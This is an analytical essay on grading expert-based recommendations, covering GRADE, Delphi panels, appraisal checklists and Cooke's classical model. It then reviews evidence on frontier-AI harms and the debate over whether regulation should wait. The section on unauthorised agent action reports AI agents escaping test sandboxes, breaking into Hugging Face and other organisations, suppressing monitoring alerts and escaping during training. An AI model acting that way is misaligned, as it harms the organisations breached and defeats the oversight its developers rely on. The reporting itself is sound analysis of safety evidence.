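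In Class III, a panel may use "suggest" if the effect is large or there is an imminent risk of severe harm. Fixed verbs would improve on current practice. The infectious disease guidelines used 42 different main verbs for the 448 recommendations that rested on expert opinion or on an evidence level that included it, and "should" and "consider" were among the most common.

Before issuing a recommendation in Classes II to IV, the panel must complete a preconditions checklist. It has to document why people need the recommendation, confirm that direct comparative evidence is missing or insufficient, and set out its reasoning. If it can't meet all the conditions, it should summarise the evidence and explain why it makes no recommendation.

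A rule from the Wuhan guideline shows how the classes work. Jin and colleagues advised that close contacts of patients should have 14 days of health observation. The figure fits an early survey in which the disease took at most 14 days to appear. Such a survey describes patients but doesn't compare observation with an alternative, so the rule seems to belong in Class III. The panel would normally have to write "Consider a 14-day observation period". Because the disease was spreading fast and could kill, the panel could probably justify "We suggest a 14-day observation period (conditional recommendation, very low certainty non-comparative evidence)". The panel originally wrote "should", its word for a strong recommendation, which the framework doesn't allow in Class III.

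Another reviewer might regard the survey as a case series, which would put the rule in Class IV and allow only the wording "consider". Nobody knows how often reviewers would disagree like this. Nagavci and colleagues developed the framework by having five reviewers try it on 30 published recommendations, with three assessing each. They revised the rules during this process and applied the final version only to the last nine recommendations. Because the rules kept changing, they did not calculate how often the reviewers agreed, and they acknowledge that the framework still needs this test. No panel has yet used the checklist on a real guideline either. Kavanagh (2009) raised a similar objection in *The GRADE System for Rating Clinical Guidelines*, arguing that there was no evidence that GRADE was reliable.

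### "Consider" or "must"

Suppose the panel behind the invented battery code adopted the framework. The code's rule against charging in a stairwell that is the only way out rests on fourteen fire reports and on knowledge of how fire blocks an escape route, so it belongs in Class IV. The code would have to say "Consider avoiding charging in the stairwell (consideration, based on expert judgement)". The doubtful rule against batteries more than two years old is also in Class IV, so it would also begin with "Consider". The class shows what kind of support a rule has, but rules in the same class can differ greatly in how likely they are to be right.

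The panel might instead call the stairwell rule a good practice statement, because the alternative sounds absurd. The framework allows these statements in clear cases. But many safety rules are not obvious enough to qualify and have no comparative studies to support them.

There are good reasons for limiting experts to "consider". It would have been a better word than "recommend" for azathioprine in 2000 and for laying babies on their front. It also suits a consultation, in which a doctor and a patient decide together and the patient bears most of the consequences. It suits shared safety rules less well, because a tenant who considers the stairwell rule and then charges a battery there anyway puts all the neighbours at risk. Nagavci and colleagues designed the framework for clinical guidelines, so this problem arises only when safety bodies borrow it.

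Medical organisations disagree on how firm a recommendation can be when it lacks evidence. The Scottish Intercollegiate Guidelines Network tells panels to make only a weak recommendation when there is no significant evidence, however strongly they feel. The American Academy of Neurology allows "compelling inferences alone" to support a recommendation.

GRADE and the Semmelweis Framework conflict most over possible catastrophes. Under GRADE, weak evidence of catastrophic harm, even a few case reports, can justify a strong recommendation against an option with modest benefits. Under the Semmelweis Framework, a recommendation that rests mainly on case reports is in Class IV, where a panel can't even use "suggest". The exception for imminent severe harm applies only in Class III, which requires data on a group of people, and no such data exist for a disaster that has never happened. Yet a rule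 supported by one poor comparative study would be in Class I or II, where the panel could still "recommend" it. Nagavci and colleagues admit this and explain that a stricter limit would have made the framework less compatible with GRADE.

GRADE's exception requires some evidence of the harm, however weak. Panels could misuse it, because almost anyone can imagine a catastrophe. Spock warned that a baby lying on its back was more likely to choke on vomit, but he had only an untested theory, so the exception wouldn't cover his warning. A panel that accepted his fear as sufficient could have told parents never to put a baby on its back, which would have made deadly advice even firmer.

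The test of regret would also have helped. If Spock was wrong about choking, parents who followed his advice were putting their babies in a position whose risks he had not checked. If the battery panel is wrong about stairwells, tenants will only have moved their batteries elsewhere. That does little harm if the building has a safe place to charge them, but much more if people start charging them beside their beds. Before writing "must", a panel should therefore find out what people will do instead.

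If the rule passes this test, a safety standard can combine a firm verb with a label that states the basis for the rule: "Residents must not charge batteries in a stairwell that is the only way out (based on expert judgement and fourteen fire reports)". The framework doesn't allow this combination, but it follows GRADE's principle that certainty and strength are separate judgements. The panel should also explain that it chose "must" because a fire would be severe and the rule places little burden on residents. The panel would struggle to write such a note for the rule on old batteries, because it doesn't know how much age adds to the risk, and a new battery can cost several hundred pounds.

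## How to judge the expert process itself

A label such as "based on expert judgement" shows readers what kind of support a rule has, but not how good the judgement is. An appraiser with a full account of the panel's work can check whether the organisers chose suitable experts and left them free to disagree. Checking whether the experts tend to be right is harder, because it requires testing them on questions with known answers.

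### How a Delphi study can go wrong

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi method around 1950 to forecast such things as the effect of technology on warfare. *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) defines the method by its anonymity, repeated questionnaires, feedback between rounds and statistical summary of the answers. Anonymity is meant to stop a senior or forceful person from swaying the rest.

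The Delphi method is now most common in medicine, and published accounts of these studies are often poor. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, examined 490 papers in full. They excluded 194 because it was unclear whether a real Delphi had taken place or how the organisers had defined consensus, and analysed 287 others.

The invented code for electric-bicycle batteries shows how a doubtful rule can win unanimous support. Its panel of fire officers and building managers backed a ban on batteries more than two years old. Suppose nobody invited a battery engineer, who might have pointed out that damage matters more than age. Olaf Helmer, one of the method's creators, preferred people with broad knowledge to "extreme specialists", but a panel can also know too little about the subject. Inviting tenants might not have helped much, since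 some studies suggest that laypeople on mixed panels tend to move towards the experts' answers.

Delphi results are hard to reproduce because they depend on who is on the panel. Khodyakov and colleagues suggest dividing the recruits at random between two panels, giving both the same questions and keeping what both support. This guards against chance differences between panels, but it can't supply expertise that all the recruits lack. The battery panel had no engineer, so neither half would have had one. Recruitment can create such gaps. In 29 per cent of the studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed, the organisers found at least some panellists by asking others for names, which tends to bring in people from the same circles.

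The next step is to check how the questions were worded and ordered. A panellist who worries only about damage may well agree that "old or damaged batteries should not be charged indoors", and the organisers would count this as support for an age limit. Markmann and colleagues found that long, abstract statements draw more moderate ratings, and Brookes and colleagues found that the order of the questions affects the answers.

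Researchers also disagree about whether to offer "I do not know" as an answer. Khodyakov and colleagues advise against it because panellists are experts who can give a best guess and revise it later. Taze and colleagues, who reviewed Delphi studies in pathology, recommend a "no opinion" option. Their advice seems right for safety panels that mix several kinds of expertise. A building manager who knows nothing about battery chemistry should be able to say so, or his guess will count as much as an engineer's vote.

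Suppose 14 of the 20 panellists (70 per cent) support the age limit in the first round. Two opponents then drop out, perhaps because they are tired of the questionnaire. In the second round nobody changes their mind, but support rises to 14 out of 18, or 78 per cent, and the organisers report this figure to the panel. By the third round another opponent has dropped out and the remaining three give way, so the vote is 17 to nil, even though nobody has learned anything new about old batteries.

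Both kinds of pressure occur in real studies. Khodyakov and colleagues write that it is not rare for half the panel or more to drop out, though the typical loss is smaller. In Schifano and Niederberger's review, the median panel size was 31 in the first round and 26 in the last. Barrios and colleagues found that panellists were more likely to move towards the group when the feedback showed more than 75 per cent agreement. When it showed less, some seemed to vote against the majority on purpose.

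A panellist may change her vote because someone gave a good reason or because she gave in. The percentages don't show which, but written comments sometimes do. However, 62 per cent of the studies in the review did not report how the organisers had analysed answers to open questions. Two or three rounds are usually enough, and extra rounds make the problem worse because people may agree just to finish.

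Finally, the organisers have to decide what counts as consensus. The second-round vote of 78 per cent passes a threshold of 70 or 75 per cent but fails one of 80. All three thresholds are common. Schifano and Niederberger found 87 studies that used 70 per cent, 49 that used 75 and 67 that used 80, and thresholds overall ranged from 40 to 100 per cent. Organisers who set the threshold after seeing the votes can therefore determine the result. When Khodyakov and colleagues compared five common types of consensus measure, the outcome ranged from consensus on almost every question to consensus on none. They advise organisers to fix the measure and the number of rounds beforehand, and to register the plan publicly so that others can check it.

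### ACCORD and the Delphi appraisal tool

The ACCORD checklist is for people writing up a consensus exercise. Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues (2024), in *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, describe how they made it. They reviewed 18 studies of how well researchers report consensus methods and drafted 56 items. After a Delphi process and three steering committee meetings, 35 items remained: 21 on methods, five on results, three on the introduction, and the rest on the title, the discussion and other information.

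Gattrell and colleagues ran their own Delphi fairly well. They set the threshold for consensus in advance, at 80 per cent agreement among at least 20 respondents, and required each item to reach it in two rounds. No member of the steering committee sat on the panel, though the committee made the final decisions on the items. Of the 133 people invited, 72 agreed to take part, and 58, 54 and 51 completed the first, second and third rounds. In the last round, 41 votes were therefore enough for consensus, which is 57 per cent of the number who had agreed to take part. There is nothing improper in this, and readers can work it out only because Gattrell and colleagues published the numbers.

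A panel could follow ACCORD perfectly while describing a badly run study. The Delphi critical appraisal tool, or DCAT, is meant to judge the conduct of the study as well. It first appeared in the RAND manual, and Grant and Khodyakov (2025), in *Proposal for a critical appraisal tool for studies using the Delphi method*, presented it to a medical readership in the BMJ that December. They write that no such tool existed for Delphi studies. Reviewers had made do with shorter lists. *Identifying ambulatory care sensitive conditions*, a review of illnesses for which good outpatient care can prevent a hospital stay, used four questions from Diamond and colleagues:

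- Were the criteria for choosing participants reproducible?
- Did the organisers state how many rounds there would be?
- Were the criteria for dropping items clear?
- Was there a stopping rule other than the number of rounds?

In the RAND version, DCAT has 16 items, which an appraiser answers with "yes", "no" or "unsure". Four core items cover anonymity, repeated rounds, statistical summaries and feedback. The other twelve cover topics including the choice of experts, drop-out, the wording of questions, a pilot test and the analysis. The appraiser then rates the study's overall quality as high, moderate, low or critically low. A "no" on any core item should lower the rating by at least one level, and so should several "no" answers on the other items.

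The battery panel would rate well because it has all four core features and kept 17 of its 20 members. It might get a "no" on expertise because of the missing engineer, but a single "no" outside the core items need not lower the rating. A high rating means only that the study "provides a reasonable representation of panelists' views", so even a harmful recommendation, such as the one for azathioprine in 2000, could have come from a Delphi with the top rating.

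The tool itself is based largely on expert judgement. Its developers drew on 15 years' experience with more than 40 Delphi studies and on a review of the literature on the method. They don't claim to have shown that higher-rated panels reach better answers.

### The JBI checklists

Reviewers who include both guidelines and consensus papers often score the guidelines with AGREE II and the consensus papers with a six-item list from JBI. The six items are:

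1. The source of the opinion is clear.
2. The source has standing in the field.
3. The interests of the people affected are central.
4. A logical argument supports the conclusions.
5. The document refers to existing literature.
6. The document logically defends any conflict with that literature.

Consensus papers, including those in the folic acid review, rarely fail appraisal. *Best evidence summary on gastrointestinal function recovery after radical cystectomy* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which covers bowel problems after bladder removal, appraised five consensus papers and gave 27 of the 30 ratings as "yes" and three as "unclear". *Evidence summary on the rehabilitative management of dysphagia during radiotherapy* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2024), which covers swallowing difficulties in cancer patients, also appraised five and gave all 30 ratings as "yes".

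A consensus document can conflict with good evidence, without clearly explaining why, and still rate highly in an appraisal. One of the five papers that Dai and colleagues appraised, a Chinese consensus on recovery after bladder surgery, supports limited use of laxatives before the operation. Dai and colleagues found that strong international evidence does not support routine bowel preparation, and they advise leaving it out. Yet they rated the paper "unclear" on the sixth item and "yes" on the rest, and described the overall quality of the literature as high.

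The items are easy to satisfy because almost any published consensus paper has named authors with suitable jobs, an argument and a list of references. No item directly covers how the panel voted, who dissented or who paid. JBI explains that expert opinion draws on practitioners' experience, so an appraiser should judge the source's authority and the logic of the argument, including how convincing it is. Benjamin Spock was famous and his baby book made a plausible argument about choking, so it would probably have passed at least the first four items.

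A separate checklist for consensus papers can still be fair if it replaces questions about studies with equally demanding questions about the panel. The six-item list omits most of these, so it is better described as lenient.

Reviewers could instead use JBI's stricter list, the *Explanation of policy statements/consensus guidelines tool*. Its seven questions cover competing interests, how the developers gathered evidence and reached their recommendations, and whether the people affected took part or were at least consulted. A consensus paper can fail these questions, so a pass is more informative. Two appraisals of five papers each, both by teams linked to Fudan University in Shanghai, can't show how strictly other people apply the shorter list, but a tool that gives almost every paper full marks does little to help someone choose between them.

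### Testing experts on questions with known answers

None of these checklists measures whether the experts are right. In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), the mathematician Roger Cooke proposed a way to measure this, now called the classical model. The experts answer the questions of interest along with seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon find out.

For each quantity, an expert gives three numbers. A fire officer asked how many battery fires a city had last year might answer 20, 60 and 150. She means there is a 5 per cent chance the true number is below 20, a 50 per cent chance it is below 60 and a 95 per cent chance it is below 150. Her three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins, with probabilities of 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent.

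If her probabilities are sound, the true answers to many such questions should fall into the bins in about those proportions. The table compares two invented experts who each answered ten seed questions.

| | Below the 5% value | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Anna | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |
| Ben | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.68 |

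Anna was overconfident. The truth fell outside her 90 per cent range six times out of ten, when it should have done so about once. To calculate the calibration score, the organisers first measure how far the observed proportions *s* are from the expected proportions *p*:

I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

An empty bin adds zero to the sum. For Anna, the sum is 2 × 0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45), or about 0.751. For Ben, it is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05), or about 0.075. The organisers multiply each sum by twice the number of questions, which gives 15.0 for Anna and 1.5 for Ben. Each expert's calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom is at least as large as their result.

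Roughly speaking, the score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. That chance is about 2 in 1,000 for a result like Anna's and about 2 in 3 for one like Ben's. With ten questions, the highest possible score is 0.83 rather than 1, and it comes from having 1, 4, 4 and 1 answers in the bins.

Calibration alone would reward people for being vague, so Cooke added an information score. For each question, the organisers take the range of all the experts' answers, extend it slightly at each end, and calculate the share rᵢ that each bin occupies. An expert's information on one question is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ), and the score is the average over all questions. Suppose the range is always 0 to 100, and Anna always answers 40, 50 and 60 while Ben always answers 20, 50 and 80. Her information score is 1.15 and his is 0.23, because her ranges are much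 narrower.

Each expert's weight is proportional to calibration multiplied by information. This gives about 0.002 for Anna and 0.155 for Ben, or roughly 1 and 99 per cent of the weight after scaling. Anna's weight is small, despite her precision, because the truth so often lay outside her ranges. The organisers may also exclude anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off, in which case Anna gets nothing. They then use the weights to average the experts' probabilities on the questions the study is meant to answer.

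### Whether the weights improve the answers

The alternative to weighting experts by performance is to weight them equally. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared the two approaches in 33 studies. Performance weights did better in all but one when tested on the same seed questions used to set them. Robert Clemen had objected in 2008 that this kind of test overstates how well the method performs.

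Colson and Cooke weighted experts by their performance on 80 per cent of the seed questions and tested the weights on the rest. On a measure that multiplies calibration by information, performance weighting scored higher than equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. It scored higher because its answers were about twice as informative, although its calibration score was only about three-quarters that of equal weighting.

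Whether equal weights are better depends on how the numbers will be used. An engineer choosing between two designs may want the narrower range. Someone setting an exposure limit for a poison may prefer equal weights, because a range that is too narrow could exclude the lethal dose. It also matters that one of the two researchers invented the method they were testing, though they published the result that went against it.

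Ten seed questions are also very few. If one of Ben's ten answers had moved from the third bin to the fourth, his calibration score would have fallen from 0.68 to 0.24. The chi-squared formula is only a rough approximation with so few questions. More seriously, seed questions have to resemble the real ones. A fire officer who estimates last year's fires well may have no idea what would happen in a kind of fire that has never occurred. And no seed question can test a panel's view of how much risk is acceptable, since that has no known answer.

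Khodyakov and colleagues advise against weighting experts' answers unless there is evidence that weighting has improved results in similar studies. They cite research in which weighting experts by their own confidence gave less accurate results than counting everyone equally.

### Expert judgement about AI

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) was an early survey of what experts wanted from AI developers. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at most mental work. The researchers contacted 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. The respondents rated 50 statements about what the companies should do and on average agreed with all of them. Ninety-eight per cent supported testing models for dangerous abilities, outside audits and assessing risks before release.

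This survey is now mainly of historical interest. It questioned respondents once, without feedback, so they weren't swayed by a reported majority but also didn't hear each other's reasons. It is also easy to agree that a company should test for danger when the question doesn't mention the cost. The 98 per cent support for testing doesn't help with the harder decision of which test result should stop a release.

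In more recent studies, experts give numerical estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) divides cyberattacks into steps and uses a Delphi process to estimate how much AI systems with given test scores would help an attacker. Smaller questions are easier to check because panelists can see which step they disagree about. The study also uses language models to simulate experts. If several simulated experts come from one model, their agreement is weak evidence because their answers draw on the same source.

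The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) about AI and biological weapons. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problems. Most of the experts did not expect AI to do this before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025.

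The forecast about the test served as a seed question, and most of the experts got it wrong. Their estimate of 1.5 per cent may still be right, because someone can misjudge how fast AI will improve and still know what terrorists could do with it. But nobody can check that estimate in the same way.

The institute found the same error in a forecasting tournament from 2022. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reports that AI experts had given AI an 8.6 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while superforecasters had given it 2.3 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had earned their title on other kinds of question, mostly in politics and economics, and their record didn't make them more accurate than the specialists here. Seed questions from a different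 subject can therefore give the most weight to people who aren't the most accurate on the subject being assessed.

*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports that recent test results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. This is a problem for an AI safety framework if the developer relies on experts to predict when it will need a safeguard. A panel that expects a dangerous ability in five years may see no hurry to prepare for it.

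AI developers have one advantage over people who write rules for rare accidents, which is a steady supply of seed questions. Before testing a new model, a company could ask its advisers for their 5, 50 and 95 per cent estimates of ten test scores, and publish the estimates with the results. After a few releases, outsiders would know which advisers often give ranges that miss the actual scores, at least on questions about what the models can do.

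## What direct evidence of harm from frontier AI exists, and whether rules should wait for more

AI safety frameworks rest on expert judgement partly because there is little direct evidence of the harms they address. As of late 2026, some of these harms have much more evidence than others. AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers without step-by-step instructions, have broken into the computer systems of real organisations. Researchers have run a randomised trial of whether chatbots help novices with laboratory biology. But nobody has yet seen people lose control of AI on a large scale, so the evidence on that risk consists of near misses and argument.

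People already blame AI for some harms that fall mostly outside the frameworks, which deal with catastrophes. A document on the Iowa Attorney General's website lists reported harms to chatbot users, including poisonings and hospitalisations for psychosis. At least eight American states are suing OpenAI over such claims, according to the Associated Press in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT. Some of these users might have come to harm anyway, and a list of cases can't show how often chatbots cause harm.

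### Biological weapons

Nobody has publicly traced an epidemic to someone who used AI, so the best evidence on this risk comes from experiments. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and the leading chatbots of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted tasks that together model how someone would build a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had a stocked laboratory and safety training but no instructions for the tasks, and the chatbots ran without their usual safety filters.

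Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). These numbers are too small to show that chatbots made no difference. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so chatbots could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

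Other results suggest a modest benefit. In keeping cells alive, 69 per cent of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, and the chatbot group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks, in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Experts and superforecasters had expected a much bigger effect on the core sequence, predicting that 27 per cent would succeed with chatbots and 12 per cent without. They overestimated the effect of AI, unlike the forecasters who underestimated its test scores.

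Chatbots help novices far more with biology tasks on a computer than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had chatbots with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of questions and design problems. Those with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate, and outscored experts on three of the four sets that had expert results. The study was small, with ten people doing the written tasks and 47 the programming ones. Still, the contrast with the laboratory trial is a reason not to treat test scores as a measure of danger, since a person who can answer a question about an experiment may be unable to do it.

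One explanation for the contrast is that novices lack manual skill, which a chatbot can't easily teach. Another is that the chatbots of 2025 gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested the second explanation in November 2026 by rereading the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. In one task, people had to choose the right materials before starting the hands-on work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the chatbot group as choosing correctly, yet only 12 finished, which made manual skill look like the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used materials and a method that could have worked.

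The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore as high as 41 per cent (12 in 29), instead of 21 per cent (12 in 56). Rodriguez and colleagues accept that the people with the wrong materials might have failed anyway. They also report that models from 2026 no longer make these mistakes. They suggest a new trial could find a larger benefit, but nobody seems to have published one yet.

Under GRADE, the evidence from this randomised trial would start at high certainty. A panel would probably lower it to low, one level for imprecision and another because decisions in late 2026 concern newer models than the ones in the trial. Hong and colleagues advise against using their result as a worst-case estimate. One of their funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, which had a representative on the trial's advisory board but no authority over the design. The researchers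 registered their plan in advance and assessed the results without knowing who was in which group, which would have made it hard for a funder to influence the main finding.

### Unauthorised action by AI agents

The evidence on cyberattacks changed in July 2026, when AI agents in an internal OpenAI test escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They stayed active in its systems for about two and a half days. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with tests of hacking ability, and reported no effect on other customers' models or data. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The damage was limited, but the agents broke into a real company's systems, and nobody had told them to.

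At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations, as Mousicos (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*. These breaches also happened during tests of hacking ability. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, an opinion piece by a manager at a security company, points out that the 2026 incidents had different causes. In some, the agents got around the barriers, while in others, testers had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly left them connected to the internet.

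This difference matters for safety frameworks. If an agent attacks a real company because it has every reason to think the company is a practice target, it has not disobeyed anyone, and more careful testers could prevent the next case. More careful testers would help less with an agent that looks for ways around a barrier, because the agent may find a way that the testers missed.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, provides the only incident rate. Agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of its 122 test runs (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*). That is 8 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5 to 14 per cent if the runs were independent. *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (CNA, 2026) attributes unauthorised actions in security evaluations that summer to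 Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents asked to hack something are probably more likely to overstep than agents booking travel, so the 8 per cent is weak evidence about ordinary use.

The companies' own counts are harder to interpret. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but told investigators about more than 80. IBTimes UK notes in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents.

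If the complaint is right, OpenAI had not made public the incidents that account for the difference between 27 and 80. The tens of thousands involve more than one company and may include much less serious events. None of these totals comes with a count of how many times agents ran without trouble. A rising total could therefore mean that agents have become harder to control, companies are running more of them, or investigators are looking more closely.

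No court has ruled on California's claims. OpenAI replied that every major AI developer has identified the same problem, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent allegedly escaped again during training. The complaint says the company's systems detected this within minutes, but training continued for two more hours until people stepped in. If the state can prove this, it would be especially informative, because evidence about how well safeguards work in practice is much scarcer than evidence about what the models can do.

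### Large-scale loss of control

No AI system has escaped human control for long and done large-scale damage, but this record is only slightly reassuring. If the annual chance of such an event, *p*, had been constant over the three years since Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, the chance of three years without one would be (1 − *p*)³. That falls to 5 per cent only when *p* reaches 63 per cent, so the record rules out only an annual risk above that. It is even weaker evidence about future models, which will be able to do more.

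The argument that people could lose control of AI agents has several steps, and there is now evidence for some of them. Agents have acted outside their instructions, and about 700 of them allegedly took part in the attack on Hugging Face. California's complaint also refers to an October report by OpenAI that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Nobody has observed agents staying out of control while people try hard to stop them.

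Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in September that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* describes how his warning drew new attention in November, when outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. The US homeland security secretary said that an unnamed contact suspected superintelligence was the cause. Investigators instead traced the outages to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity, and neither officials nor the companies reported any sign of malicious AI.

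The outages are therefore not evidence for or against Amodei's forecast. The forecast is also hard to test, because it is about what agents could do. If the internet is still working normally in September 2027, he could reasonably say that the ability existed but nobody used it.

### The case for waiting

People who want regulators to wait usually believe that costly rules need good evidence of harm, that this evidence is missing for AI, and that waiting will produce it without too much harm in the meantime. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote several statements of this view before criticising it. Some come from the 2024 debate over SB 1047, a Californian bill on catastrophic risks from advanced AI models. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from such models.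 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, writing that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. The investor Martin Casado wants new rules only once people understand what AI adds to the risks of existing computer systems.

People who want rules to wait for more evidence can find good examples in medicine. Benjamin Spock's advice on infant sleep and the panel's recommendation of azathioprine both show that acting confidently on thin evidence can kill people. AI rules could go wrong in similar ways. A law written in early 2025 might have restricted any chatbot that scored well on virology questions, which could have kept a useful tool from medical researchers. The laboratory trial later found that high-scoring chatbots gave novices no clear advantage in completing the core sequence.

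A mistaken rule can also be hard to remove. Companies that have paid to comply may want to keep it because it burdens new competitors. And if regulators act on speculative harms, they have no obvious place to stop. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from advanced AI are not meaningful, because no past data exist to calibrate them.

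Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors take a more moderate position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024). In the passage that Casper and colleagues quote, Bommasani's group asks for a high standard of evidence only where a policy is "highly committal". The group also sets milestones for research on what AI adds to each risk and on possible responses, and calls for incident reporting and monitoring. On this view, a regulator could ask companies to report break-ins by their AI agents well before it had enough evidence to ban a type of model.

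The evidence also ages quickly. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, its results appeared in February 2026, and by November the chatbots it used were out of date. The International AI Safety Report (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and many other researchers, calls the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments may impose useless measures if they act early, but if they wait, they may be unprepared when a risk appears suddenly.

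### The case against waiting

Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is essential, but deny that enough of it will emerge on its own. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft never published a report on the technical and management decisions that led Bing Chat to threaten some of its users in 2023. OpenAI is a later example if California's figures are right, since 27 of its more than 80 incidents were public, although it did publish a detailed account of the Hugging Face attack.

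Some harms are also easier to study than others. Testing whether a chatbot answers virology questions is quick and cheap, while a laboratory trial with 153 people takes months, and nobody can run a trial of a catastrophe. A regulator who acts only on existing evidence will therefore tend to neglect the harms that are hardest to measure. Casper and colleagues compare this with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine times without disaster before it exploded in 1986. The successful flights were one reason engineers neglected warnings.

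They also argue that industries have long used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They print a 2024 letter on AI next to a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress on tobacco, and invite readers to guess which is which. The two are hard to tell apart. They add that the article didn't disclose the commercial affiliations of five of Bommasani's group, including a vice-president at Meta and several company founders. An appraiser would mark the article down on editorial independence for this.

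The tobacco comparison shows that people can misuse a demand for evidence, but not that the demand is wrong for AI. By 1965 researchers had compared large numbers of smokers and non-smokers, and the industry wanted regulators to disregard the results. Nobody has comparable results on AI catastrophes. Undisclosed interests justify checking an argument more carefully, but not rejecting it.

Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is a distinction between rules on what developers may do and rules on how they go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is an example of the first kind, and a nutrition label requirement is an example of the second. They accept that limited evidence can be a reason to postpone bans, but argue that it is a reason to adopt documentation and disclosure rules quickly, because these rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including registers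 of advanced models, outside risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States had fully adopted one.

One objection is that paperwork is a burden. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest developers have already promised to do much of the work, but this applies less to small companies that have made no such promises. Another objection is that disclosure could lead to stricter rules later. They reply that this would happen only if the disclosed facts persuaded people that stricter rules were necessary, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. That seems right in principle, though a long list of minor incidents, with no total to compare them against, could also alarm people needlessly.

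Governments can also pay for evidence. *Silicon meets DNA*, a November 2026 article in the Hindustan Times, describes a new British AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. One of the lab's aims is to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. Its results may be excellent, but readers will want to know how much say the two companies have in what it studies and publishes.

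### Who brings evidence to regulators

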